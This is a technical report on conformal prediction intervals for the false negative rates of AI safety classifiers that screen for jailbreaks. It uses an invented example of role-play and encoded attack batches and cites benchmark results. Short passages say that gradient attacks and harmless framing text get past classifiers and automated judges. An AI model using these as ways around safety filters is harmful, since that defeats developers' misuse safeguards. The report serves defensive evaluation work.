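# Locally adaptive conformal intervals for the error rates of AI safety classifiers under changing test data

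## Safety classifiers, their error rates, and what coverage means

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt or an output of an AI system as harmful or harmless. Developers run it alongside a language model to screen users' prompts, the model's answers, or both. It is meant to catch harmful content and jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a language model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Every safety classifier misses some harmful items, and the share it misses differs between kinds of attack and changes over time. Measuring that share on past test data therefore gives a developer only a rough idea of what it will be on the next test. Split conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the width of an interval from the errors of earlier predictions, gives a range for the share missed on the next test and a stated chance that the range will contain it.

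### From a score to a label

Many safety classifiers are themselves language models. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 so that its output on any conversation begins with "safe" or "unsafe", followed, for unsafe content, by the categories it violates. The probability of that opening word serves as the classifier's score. The ShieldGemma Team at Google (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, did much the same with "Yes" and "No" as replies to the question whether a text violates a given policy. In their experiments the score was

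$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

so that a text with probability 0.6 on "Yes" and 0.2 on "No" scores 0.75. The team computed one such score for each type of harm and took the highest as the overall score.

A safety classifier flags items that score above a chosen threshold and passes the rest. The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it passes, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. In an invented test set of 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 might pass 20 harmful prompts and flag 30 harmless ones, for a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 3%. With a threshold of 0.3, it might pass only 12 harmful prompts but flag 80 harmless ones, for rates of 12% and 8%. Lowering the threshold can only turn passes into flags, so improving both rates at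 once requires a better classifier.

Where to put the threshold depends on which error is worse. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, written in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, recommends a restrictive setting for clinical tools and child safety, where a single miss can be unacceptable, and a permissive one for consumer chat, where wrongly blocking users is the bigger problem. Adjusting the threshold is possible only if the classifier provides a score. The ShieldGemma Team listed the lack of a score as a limitation of some earlier tools, which returned only yes or no.

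These error rates now affect when companies release models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the AI developer Anthropic on the classifiers around its model Claude Fable 5, which are separate systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from responding. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Such a standard requires a measured error rate and some idea of how well that measurement will hold for future attacks.

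### Measuring the rates

To measure either rate, a developer needs items whose correct label is known, which usually means paying people to read them. The ShieldGemma Team sent each item to three raters and took the majority vote. Of their 4,500 test items, 2,671 were harmless, so only the other 1,829 can be used to measure the false negative rate. Artificial Analysis pooled three public datasets into 7,232 prompts, of which 5,083 came from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a public chatbot. About 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are toxic, so a batch of 1,000 similar prompts would contain only about 70 harmful ones from which to estimate the false negative rate.

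Labels also depend on a policy. Datasets define "harmful" differently, as the ShieldGemma Team complained, and a classifier trained on one definition will score worse when tested on another. Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. It reached 0.945 on prompts from their own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat. Some of that drop comes from the measure, which tends to fall when harmful items are rare, but Llama Guard had also never trained on ToxicChat's definition of toxicity.

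### Why one figure misleads

Meta's in-house results for Llama Guard 4, a later version that handles images as well as text, show how much a single figure can leave out. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* reports them as recall, the share of harmful items caught. The false negative rate is 100% minus recall.

| Test material | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 31% | 11% |
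| Text in seven other languages | 57% | 3% |
| One image | 59% | 9% |
| Several images | 39% | 9% |

The simple average of the four false negative rates is 46.5%, and each rate differs from it by more than seven points. Each row is also an average, over hazard categories or languages. Part of the gap between English and the other languages may be a threshold effect. The classifier both misses more and flags less outside English, as it would if its scores were lower overall there.

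Error rates also differ between attack families. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports that jailbreaks built from fixed templates got past fine-tuned safety classifiers 1% of the time. An attack that rewords its prompt over several attempts succeeded 3.3% of the time, with a reduced number of attempts. The main threat Leong could demonstrate came from gradient attacks, in which a program uses the classifier's internals to search for a string of characters that lowers the score. A test set containing only template jailbreaks would have put the error rate near 1% and missed the threat from gradient attacks.

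Then there is noise. If a classifier misses each harmful item independently with probability $p$, the false negative rate it shows on $n$ harmful items has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Inan and colleagues' annotated data included 3,915 prompts on criminal planning and 89 on suicide and self-harm. They used a random quarter of the data for evaluation, or roughly 979 and 22 of these prompts. If the true miss rate were 20% in both categories, the measured rate would have a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points for criminal planning and 8.5 for self-harm, so a measured self-harm miss rate of 10% or 30% would be unsurprising. This calculation probably understates the variation for jailbreaks, because prompts in one test set are often variants of a few templates and tend to succeed or fail together.

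A standard confidence interval accounts only for this noise. When Leong used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as a second classifier, it flagged 83.7% of 49 adversarial prompts, with a lower confidence bound of 71%. Its miss rate was therefore 16.3%, with an upper bound of 29%. These bounds account for chance in which 49 prompts were drawn from a larger supply of similar ones, but not for the possibility that next month's prompts will be of a different kind.

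The inputs a classifier receives may well stop resembling those on which its developer calibrated it. Leong lists four ways this can happen: attackers adapt to what gets through, ordinary language changes, users mix languages within a message, and some attacks chain harmless-looking pieces into a harmful whole. A classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until labels arrive, which can take days or weeks with periodic offline checks.

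The classifier changes too. According to figures NVIDIA reproduces, Llama Guard 4's false negative rate was ten points lower than Llama Guard 3's on single-image prompts but two points higher on non-English text. A record of past error rates that spans such an update combines the error rates of two different classifiers. Changing the threshold has the same effect.

### Batches, and the ways they change

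This suggests predicting the error rate for one batch at a time. A batch is a set of labelled test items that a developer evaluates together, such as one week's prompts from one attack family. If this week's role-play jailbreaks include 400 harmful prompts and the classifier labels 40 of them safe, the batch's false negative rate is 10%.

This report uses one invented example throughout. A developer tests a safety classifier every week and has kept 100 past labelled batches as calibration batches, which are used only to set the width of the interval, not to fit any model. Half are role-play batches, in which the user asks the language model to play a character without rules. Each has about 400 harmful prompts, and the classifier misses 10% of them on average. The other half are encoded batches, in which the request is hidden in a cipher or an unusual text format. Each has about 50 harmful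 prompts, and the classifier misses 20% of them on average.

The two families differ in spread as well as in average. By the formula above, chance alone moves the rate of a role-play batch by about 1.5 points and that of an encoded batch by about 5.7. Data are heteroskedastic when the spread of errors differs between kinds of batch, as it does here. A six-point prediction error would be common for an encoded batch but unusual for a role-play batch.

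Predicting the next batch's error rate from past batches depends on exchangeability, which means that the batches have the same joint distribution in any order. Suppose three batches have false negative rates of 8%, 11% and 15%. Under exchangeability, the sequence 8, 11, 15 was as probable as any of the other five orders, so the dates of the batches carry no information about their rates. The batches need not be independent of each other or all of one kind. For example, role-play and encoded batches in a random, stable mixture are exchangeable. If there are 100 past batches and one new one, exchangeability gives the new batch a 1 in 101 chance of taking any given place when all 101 are ranked by error rate, ignoring ties.

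Drift is any change over time in the distribution that batches come from, and it breaks exchangeability. Suppose attackers find a new style of role-play prompt, and the average miss rate for role-play batches rises from 10% to 18% over two months. The latest batch then has a much greater than 1 in 101 chance of having the highest miss rate so far.

Covariate shift is a narrower change, in which the mix of batch features changes but the distribution of the error rate for a batch with given features does not. If encoded batches go from half of all batches to three quarters, the average false negative rate rises from 15% to 17.5%, even though the classifier does no worse on either family. The distinction matters for repair because, under covariate shift, the old encoded batches still represent the new ones but make up too small a share of the record. After the change in role-play style, the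 old role-play batches are misleading whatever weight they are given.

### What "right 90% of the time" means

An interval for a batch's false negative rate covers if it contains the rate computed after the batch is labeled. Marginal coverage is the probability that this happens, averaged over all batches. Conditional coverage is the same probability for batches of a given kind. A method can have the intended marginal coverage and still produce intervals that miss the rate far too often for a particular kind of batch.

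Suppose that in the running example, the underlying miss rate in each family varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, in addition to sampling noise. Adding the two variances gives a total standard deviation of about 3.8 points for role-play batches and 6.7 for encoded ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an interval extending 8.9 points to either side of every prediction covers 98% of role-play batches and 82% of encoded batches. Because the two families are equally common, marginal coverage is 90%, which meets the target. But the interval misses 18% of encoded batches, nearly twice the 10% implied by the target, and is wider than necessary for role-play batches. Half-widths of about 6.3 points for role-play batches and 10.9 for encoded batches would bring coverage to 90% in each family.

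The 90% coverage also depends on the mix of families. When encoded batches make up three quarters of the total, the constant-width interval covers 0.25 × 98% + 0.75 × 82% = 86% of all batches, even though its coverage within each family is unchanged. The shortfall is modest here because the two families' coverage rates are fairly close. For an attack family that was absent from the calibration batches, the calibration data set no lower limit on coverage.

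An interval from 0% to 100% always covers the true error rate, but it is useless. The developer needs to predict the false negative rate of next week's batch before its labels exist, using an interval that contains the true rate 90% of the time and is as narrow as the 100 calibration batches allow.

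## Deciding what the interval should cover and preparing the batches

Conformal prediction suits the running example because its guarantee applies to a future observation, such as the false negative rate of next week's batch. The guarantee does not extend to a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the classifier's long-run miss rate on all role-play jailbreaks. Intervals for the two look alike on a chart, and a developer who confuses them will usually get one that is far too narrow.

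### Four possible targets

A confidence interval is a range for a fixed rate. Suppose a developer draws 100 harmful prompts at random from a large pool, and the classifier misses 5 of them. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method for proportions, consists of the pool-wide miss rates that are reasonably compatible with this count. At 95% confidence, its lower limit $p_L$ and upper limit $p_U$ solve

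$$P(X \ge 5 \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 5 \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of misses in 100 independent draws. The solutions are about 1.6% and 11.3%. If the pool's true miss rate were 11.3%, a count of five or fewer would turn up in only one such test out of 40. The method captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, and the interval shrinks as the test grows: 500 misses in 10,000 prompts would give a range less than one percentage point wide.

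A prediction interval is a range for the next observation, so it has to allow for that observation's own variation as well as for uncertainty about the average. Luko and Neubauer (2011), in *Statistical Intervals Part 2*, worked out both from the same 22 measurements, which had a mean of 13.71 and a standard deviation of 3.55. Their 95% confidence interval for the mean ran from 12.14 to 15.28. The prediction interval for the twenty-third measurement is

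$$13.71 \pm 2.080 \times 3.55 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{22}}$$

or roughly 6.2 to 21.3, almost five times as wide. More data would shrink the 1/22 under the root but not the 1.

The same gap occurs with a safety classifier. If it misses 40 of 400 prompts in a role-play batch, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 7% to 13%. But role-play rates in the running example have a total standard deviation of about 3.8 percentage points, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. Next week's rate would fall inside this week's 95% interval only a little over 40% of the time.

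Toxicologists have dealt with this problem for years, because they use records of past control groups of untreated animals to predict what a future control group will look like. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed multinomial data with application to historical controls* (2026) uses 13 past groups of rats of each sex to predict lung findings in a future group of 30. Such data are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than a single constant rate would produce. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) points out that a simple interval computed from one past sample does not account for this extra variation, and replaces it with intervals from models of how groups vary. These models assume a family of distributions, which conformal prediction does not, but they work with very few groups. A conformal method needs about 20 past groups to give a finite 95% interval,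 so 13 would not be enough. The developer has 100 batches and a 90% target, so can use a conformal method and avoid the assumption.

Conformal prediction can also produce a set of labels for a single item, such as a prompt. The set might contain "harmful", "harmless" or both. With 90% coverage, the set includes the correct label for 90% of prompts. A developer could send every prompt with a two-label set to a human reviewer, but could not use the coverage figure to work out how many harmful prompts the classifier will let through next week.

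Finally, a developer may want to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate below a limit. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that screen emails. Calibrating the threshold for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 lowered the false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8% but raised the false negative rate from 6.2% to 12.5%. The control of false positives depends on future legitimate emails being exchangeable with the calibration emails.

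Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration (Punjabi, *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, ICML 2026) does not need stable traffic in that way, because it sets a separate threshold for each prompt by comparing the prompt with paraphrases of itself. If a harmless prompt and nine paraphrases of it are exchangeable, each has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the highest score. A rule that flags the original only when it outscores all nine paraphrases will then wrongly flag harmless prompts at most 10% of the time, even if next month's users ask about entirely different things. This guarantee can fail if a language model writes the paraphrases and tends to smooth out odd phrasing, because the user's own wording may then score highest more than 10% of the time.

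Punjabi tested five classifiers, Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4, on 150 benign "anchor" prompts from two public collections. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of the benign paraphrases. Calibration brought false positive rates to between 11% and 23%, but it also reduced the share of jailbreaks caught on JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 caught 42%, and the other four caught only 10–14%, about as often as the calibrated classifiers flag harmless text. A flag from one of those four therefore gives almost no information about whether a text is harmful. Punjabi suggests using the procedure to diagnose whether a classifier has learned to treat paraphrases alike, which may be its better use given these results. The procedure's guarantee also covers only false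 positives, while the running example is about false negatives.

### Why whole batches are the units

The developer's 100 calibration batches hold 22,500 harmful prompts, 20,000 in role-play batches and 2,500 in encoded ones. Prompts in the same batch share templates, labellers and the week they date from, so they also share whatever made that week easy or hard for the classifier. Treating them as 22,500 separate data points would therefore greatly overstate the precision. In the example, a role-play batch's miss rate has a variance of 14.5 squared percentage points around the family average, and chance in drawing the 400 prompts explains only 2.25 of that. For estimating the family's average miss rate, those 400 prompts give about as much information as 62 prompts from 62 different weeks.

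Pooling also changes the miss rate because it gives larger batches more weight. Half of the batches are role-play, but they contain 89% of the prompts. The pooled miss rate is 11.1%, while the average across batches is 15%.

Real jailbreak tests have this structure too. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applied attacks from several families to 264 seed prompts, which are plain requests for harmful content. Averaged over eight open-weight language models, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding tricks, direct overrides and small changes to the wording were between 12.0% and 14.9%. These are success rates against language models, not miss rates of a safety classifier, but the grouping is the same. Results also depend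 on each other across attack families because every family uses the same seeds, so an unusually easy seed can raise several rates at once.

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) models such data in two steps. Each group gets its own distribution at random, and the observations in the group are then independent draws from that distribution. Predicting another observation from a group already in the data is fairly easy, since ordinary conformal prediction works within the group. Predicting an observation from a new group is harder. Once any group has contributed more than one observation, the new observation is not exchangeable with the pooled data, because some of the old observations share a group with each other and the new one shares a group with none of them.

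One solution is to pick a single observation at random from each group and discard the rest. The remaining observations are exchangeable with the new one, but the interval depends heavily on which observations are picked. With 100 simulated groups of 100 observations, Dunn and colleagues found that the upper limit of a 90% interval could fall anywhere from 1.6 to 3.6. Averaging over 100 draws narrowed that range to 2.4 to 2.7. They could prove only 80% coverage for the averaged version, though in simulations it stayed near 90%.

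Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, closed that gap. They defined hierarchical exchangeability as two conditions: the groups are exchangeable with each other, and the observations within each group are exchangeable too. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, gives every calibration group the same total weight and divides it equally among the group's observations. With $K$ calibration groups, where group $k$ has $N_k$ observations with prediction errors $s_{k,i}$, the half-width of the interval is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of

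$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k} \frac{1}{(K+1)N_k}\,\delta_{s_{k,i}} \;+\; \frac{1}{K+1}\,\delta_{\infty}$$

Here $\delta_s$ is a point mass at the error size $s$, and the last term gives one group's share of the weight to the new group, whose errors are unknown and might be arbitrarily large. With the developer's 100 batches, each batch would get a weight of 1/101, so a prompt from a batch of 50 encoded prompts would count eight times as much as one from a batch of 400 role-play prompts.

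Under hierarchical exchangeability the interval covers a new observation from a new group with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and at most $1-\alpha+2/(K+1)$ if no two groups have tied errors. Lee and colleagues also showed that averaging over random draws amounts to running their method on resampled data. It therefore has the full $1-\alpha$ guarantee after all, provided that the group sizes are exchangeable as well. Their simulations aimed for 80% coverage and used half of the groups for calibration:

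| Method | Coverage, 20 groups of 2 | Mean width | Coverage, 100 groups of 5 | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
| One observation per group | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |
| Average of the groups' error distributions | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| Intervals within groups, then across groups | 89.4% | 5.75 | 96.3% | 6.34 |

With few groups, reserving a share for the new group makes the interval wide, and omitting that share (the third row) leaves coverage below the target. With 100 groups, the first three methods give nearly the same results.

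All of these methods predict one observation in a new group. The developer wants the error rate of a whole new batch, which simplifies the problem. Once each past batch is summarized by its features and a single error rate, every group contains one observation, and hierarchical conformal prediction becomes ordinary split conformal prediction on 100 data points. The rest of the example uses this version, which discards the detail inside each batch but correctly counts the data as 100 points rather than 22,500.

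Developers whose test items are interchangeable have an alternative. *Batch Predictive Inference* (Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2024) builds distribution-free intervals for the mean of a future batch directly from single items, and these can be informative even when the calibration set is smaller than the batch. The method requires each new item to be exchangeable with each old one, as when a developer draws every test at random from one fixed pool of prompts. It would not suit role-play batches whose miss rate changes from week to week, because the interval would reflect the 1.5 points of chance variation in a batch of 400 and leave out most of the 3.8 points of total variation.

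A developer may also want to use labels that arrive before a batch is complete. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the hierarchical method to this case. The early labels cannot be added directly to the calibration data, because a group with only 20 labels so far is not comparable with complete groups. The method instead removes a randomly chosen past group from the calibration set and treats the new group as if it had that group's size, with the remaining observations still to come. It then uses part of the early data to adjust the predictions to the new group. On US census data about the incomes of immigrant workers in California, using 20 early observations cut the average interval width by two thirds, from about \$531,000 to \$175,000, with coverage of 93.8% against a target of 90%.

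The guarantee requires a group's size to be unrelated to its distribution. The running example violates this requirement because encoded batches are smaller and the classifier misses a larger share of their items. Mallick and colleagues found that moderate violations need not do much harm in practice, but a careful developer would apply the method to each attack family separately. Even then, the method predicts the next item, not the final rate of the batch.

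### Features, splits and labelling rules

The interval for next week's batch can depend only on what the developer knows before anyone labels the batch. In the running example, these features are the attack family, the language, the batch size and the classifier's mean score on the batch, which is available as soon as the classifier has run. In a batch of known attacks, a low mean score is a sign that the classifier may miss many of them.

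Some features depend on information that is available only after a batch has been labelled or scored. The spread of a false negative rate, for example, depends on the number of harmful items. A developer knows that number in advance if testers wrote every prompt as an attack, but in a sample of user traffic the number is known only after labelling. The developer then has to use the total number of items, or a guess at the harmful share, instead. The attack family raises a similar problem. If reviewers call a batch "novel" because the classifier did badly on it, the feature depends on the outcome. Maple and colleagues use a taxonomy that sorts attacks by how they work, with fixed rules for deciding between categories, and a developer can apply such rules before seeing any results.

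Next, the developer needs to divide the record into batches for fitting the predictor and batches for calibration, keeping all batches that share a template or a set of seeds on the same side of the split. Suppose a role-play template gets past the classifier 30% of the time, and batches built on it end up on both sides. The predictor will have learned about the template from the fitting batches and will look accurate on the calibration batches, so the interval will be too narrow for a new batch with new templates. If each week's role-play and encoded batches came from the same seeds, the developer's 100 batches would form only 50 clusters, and it would be safer to treat the week as the unit. However, if future batches will keep reusing the old templates, a split that allows some reuse represents them better.

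Overlaps are easy to miss. Maple and colleagues had a rule against testing any model that was used to create or tune the attacks. They discovered only after running the benchmark that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had helped generate the prompts for one attack and was also on the test list, under the slightly different name of its hosted version. It had also been used to tune the attacks, so its measured vulnerability may be too high. They plan to match models by their underlying weights in the next release. For prompts, the equivalent is to record which template each one came from, since a search for identical text will not find two versions of the same template.

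The labelling rules also have to stay fixed, or the developer has to be able to reapply them. The benchmark's labelling standard offers a good way to do this by having raters give each response two separate scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. A separate document turns these scores into a verdict, and for most hazards a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. If the policy changes, a developer who has kept both scores can recompute the old verdicts without paying anyone to reread the responses. However, recomputed verdicts may be less reliable than the originals, because on 40 responses that nine people rated independently, reliability was 0.88 for the verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two scores.

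Changes to the classifier are easier to handle, because the labels describe the items and stay valid when the classifier changes. After updating the classifier or changing its threshold, the developer can rerun it on the stored items, so that all the error rates in the record come from the same classifier. This fails if the new version was trained on the old items, because it will then do better on them than on new ones.

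### When the labels are wrong

So far the example has treated the labels as correct. Suppose instead that people labelled 1,000 items as harmful, but 30 of these are actually harmless and the classifier rightly passed them. Suppose also that it misses 2% of the 970 harmful items, or about 19. The developer counts 49 misses in 1,000 and reports a false negative rate of 4.9%, more than twice the true 2%. A perfect classifier would have scored 3% on the same items. In general, if a share $c$ of the items labelled harmful is really harmless and the classifier passes all of those, a true miss rate $m$ shows up as

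$$m_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,m + c$$

so the distortion is worst for the best classifiers. At a true rate of 20%, the same 3% of bad labels would raise the measured rate only to 22.4%.

Errors in the other direction, where harmful items are labelled harmless, hide misses. Suppose the classifier misses 100 of 1,000 harmful items, and the labeller wrongly marks 60 of those 100 as harmless. The developer then counts 40 misses among 940 harmful items, a miss rate of 4.3% instead of 10%. This is a danger when another language model does the labelling, because it may well misjudge the same texts as the classifier.

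Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured how closely such automated judges agree with people. The test used 596 model responses from the validation set of HarmBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, with the majority vote of three human annotators as the reference. One judge was a classifier trained for this task, and the other three were small general-purpose language models instructed to grade the response. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that people agree with. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

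| Judge | Precision | Recall | Responses judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

People judged about 45% of the responses harmful. The reported attack success rate for the same responses would range from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge.

Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This works well for the HarmBench classifier, lowering 53% to 44%, but it doesn't help with a judge that misses most of the harm, such as Qwen2.5-7B, whose 8% stays at about 8%. Adding harmless framing text to unchanged harmful content reversed between 57% and 100% of the general-purpose models' correct "harmful" verdicts, but only 3.4% of the trained classifier's. An attack that used the trained classifier's own weights reversed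 21 of 30 verdicts. The study covers a single dataset and small open models with untuned instructions, so current frontier models may judge much better. Developers still have good reason to check the judge before trusting a batch's labels.

Other recent checks also found automated judges that miss harmful responses. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a panel of three automated evaluators agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 examples but missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks. People rechecked only the examples where the evaluators disagreed with the first human label, so any mistakes common to both went uncorrected. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an automated grader had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.69 against one human annotator on 618 responses. The grader had been split or had abstained on most of these responses, so the figures are worse than they would be on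 a random sample. But the annotator also disagreed with the grader on 17 of 80 responses where it had been unanimous.

Some label error is tolerable, because a conformal interval is a range for the rate that the developer will measure with the same labelling process. If that process makes the same kinds of mistakes every week, the guarantee still holds for the measured rate, though not for the true rate. Mistakes that vary are a bigger problem. The evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 33% of jailbreaks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a change in the mix of topics could by itself change the measured rate. When mistakes vary by topic, topic should be one of the batch features. Switching to a new judge halfway through the record is worse, because it has the same effect as switching classifiers, and the developer would need to relabel the old batches with the new judge.

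A developer also cannot assume that a judge's error rates on one dataset will hold on another. On human-labelled responses, Maple and colleagues found that their automated evaluator passed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it had flagged safe responses that often throughout the benchmark, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses. It flagged 18.65% under attack and 11.08% without an attack, so its error rates on the benchmark must have been quite different from those on the labelled sample.

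The developer therefore has to audit labels from the calibration batches themselves. Starting with the apparent misses takes the least work. In the example above, rereading all 49 would find the 30 mislabelled items and bring the estimate back to 2%. Hidden misses would remain among the items that both the labeller and the classifier marked harmless, and finding them requires rereading a random sample from that group. The developer has to use the same rule for choosing what to reread in past batches and in next week's. Otherwise the calibration batches would have cleaner labels than the batch the interval is meant to cover.

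## Computing an interval of constant width

The simplest conformal interval extends the same distance to either side of every prediction. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s, but their version refits the predictor for every value the new outcome might take. *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, 2002) removed the refitting by using one part of the data to fit the predictor and the other to measure its errors. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2017) proved that the resulting intervals cover the outcome at least as often as intended and, under a mild condition, only slightly more often.

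### The procedure

In the running example, the target coverage $1-\alpha$ is 90% and the number of calibration batches $n$ is 100.

1. Fit a predictor of the false negative rate on older batches that are not in the calibration set. Here the predictor is just the average for each attack family, 10% for role-play and 20% for encoded batches.
2. Compute the absolute residual of each calibration batch, which is the distance between its actual and predicted rates. A role-play batch with 52 misses in 400 has a rate of 13% and a residual of 3 points. An encoded batch with 7 misses in 50 has a rate of 14% and a residual of 6 points.
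3. Sort the 100 residuals and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. Since $101 \times 0.9 = 90.9$, $k$ is 91.
4. Add this residual to the prediction for the new batch, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

In symbols, if $\hat\mu(x)$ is the predicted rate for a batch with features $x$, and $R_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest residual, the interval is

$$\hat\mu(X_{n+1}) \pm R_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

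Suppose the 91st smallest residual is 8.9 points. The interval is then 1.1% to 18.9% for a new role-play batch and 11.1% to 28.9% for a new encoded batch. If an interval extends below 0%, the developer can cut it off there without losing coverage.

Lei and colleagues warn that intervals built from a predictor's errors on its own fitting data can fall far short of their target coverage. The original method, now called full conformal prediction, avoids this problem by refitting the predictor with the new batch included, once for each candidate value of that batch's error rate. It uses every batch for both fitting and calibration, and the extra computing would be trivial for a predictor as simple as two averages. But it needs the fitting batches to be exchangeable with the new one. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that split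 conformal prediction needs this only of the calibration batches, given the fitting batches. The developer can therefore fit the predictor on old batches that no longer resemble current ones. The intervals may be wider but will still be valid.

### Why the interval covers

In the proof, we can treat the predictor as fixed because the developer fitted it on other data. If the 100 calibration batches and the new batch are exchangeable, so are their 101 residuals, because the same formula produces each one. If we also assume for now that no two residuals are equal, the new residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101.

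The interval covers the new rate exactly when the new residual is no larger than the 91st smallest of the old ones. That happens exactly when the new residual ranks 91st or lower among all 101. If it does, at most 90 old residuals are smaller, so the 91st smallest old one must be larger. If it ranks 92nd or higher, at least 91 old residuals are smaller. Coverage is therefore

$$P\left(R_{n+1} \le R_{(k)}\right) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{91}{101} \approx 90.1\%$$

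Rounding up to reach $k$ adds less than one rank, so coverage without ties lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. Lei and colleagues added the upper limit. For the developer, coverage therefore cannot exceed 91%.

The extra 1 in $n+1$ represents the new batch. Without it, we would take the 90th smallest of 100 residuals, and coverage would be 90/101, or 89.1%. The shortfall from 90% is small with 100 batches but matters more with 20.

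The proof holds even if the predictor is inaccurate. A poor predictor has large residuals on the calibration batches too, so the interval widens to match. If the rates follow the normal distributions assumed earlier, a predictor that ignores the attack family and always predicts 15% needs a half-width of about 11.8 points for 90% coverage, compared with 8.9 for the family averages. A predictor that always predicts 0% gives an interval from 0% to about 26% for every batch. All three predictors give valid intervals, but the last one's is of little use for role-play batches.

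The developer has to choose the predictor before looking at the calibration residuals. Trying several predictors and keeping the one with the smallest calibration errors breaks the guarantee, because those errors are then smaller than the ones to expect on a new batch. Picking the narrowest interval from several random splits has the same flaw. Lei and colleagues considered a valid way to combine $N$ splits by computing each interval at level $1-\alpha/N$ and keeping only the values that are in all of them. They showed that under fairly general conditions the result is wider than the interval from a single split, and recommended using just one split.

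Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the method on Boston house prices, with 99 calibration examples in each of 100 splits. At a 90% target, their intervals covered 93.6%, 97.5% and 97.7% of test prices for three versions of the predictor. This coverage is too high, although they took it as confirmation because it was at least as high as promised. With 99 calibration examples, random splits and few ties, average coverage should be almost exactly 90%, so either the splits were not random or the software produced wider intervals than the published formula.

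### How many batches it takes

If $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no $k$-th smallest residual, and the method can guarantee coverage only with an infinitely wide interval (for an error rate, 0% to 100%). A finite interval requires $\alpha(n+1) \ge 1$, which means at least 9 calibration batches for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. At these minimum sizes the half-width is the largest residual, so a single unusual batch determines it. The developer's 100 batches are just enough for a 99% interval, but the interval's width would depend entirely on the worst prediction among them.

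If the developer calibrates each attack family separately, each family needs the minimum number of batches. Fifty batches per family is enough at 90%, but a family that first appeared six weeks ago, with one batch a week, does not yet have enough for its own interval.

### What one calibration set can deliver

The 90.1% figure is an average over calibration sets as well as over new batches, but the developer has only one calibration set. If the residuals in that set happen to be small, the interval will be too narrow for every future batch until the developer recalibrates.

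Vovk (2012) showed in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* how much coverage varies between calibration sets. If the batches are independent draws from one distribution (a stronger condition than exchangeability) and there are no ties, the coverage that a given calibration set provides follows a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. For the developer this is Beta(91, 10), which has a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

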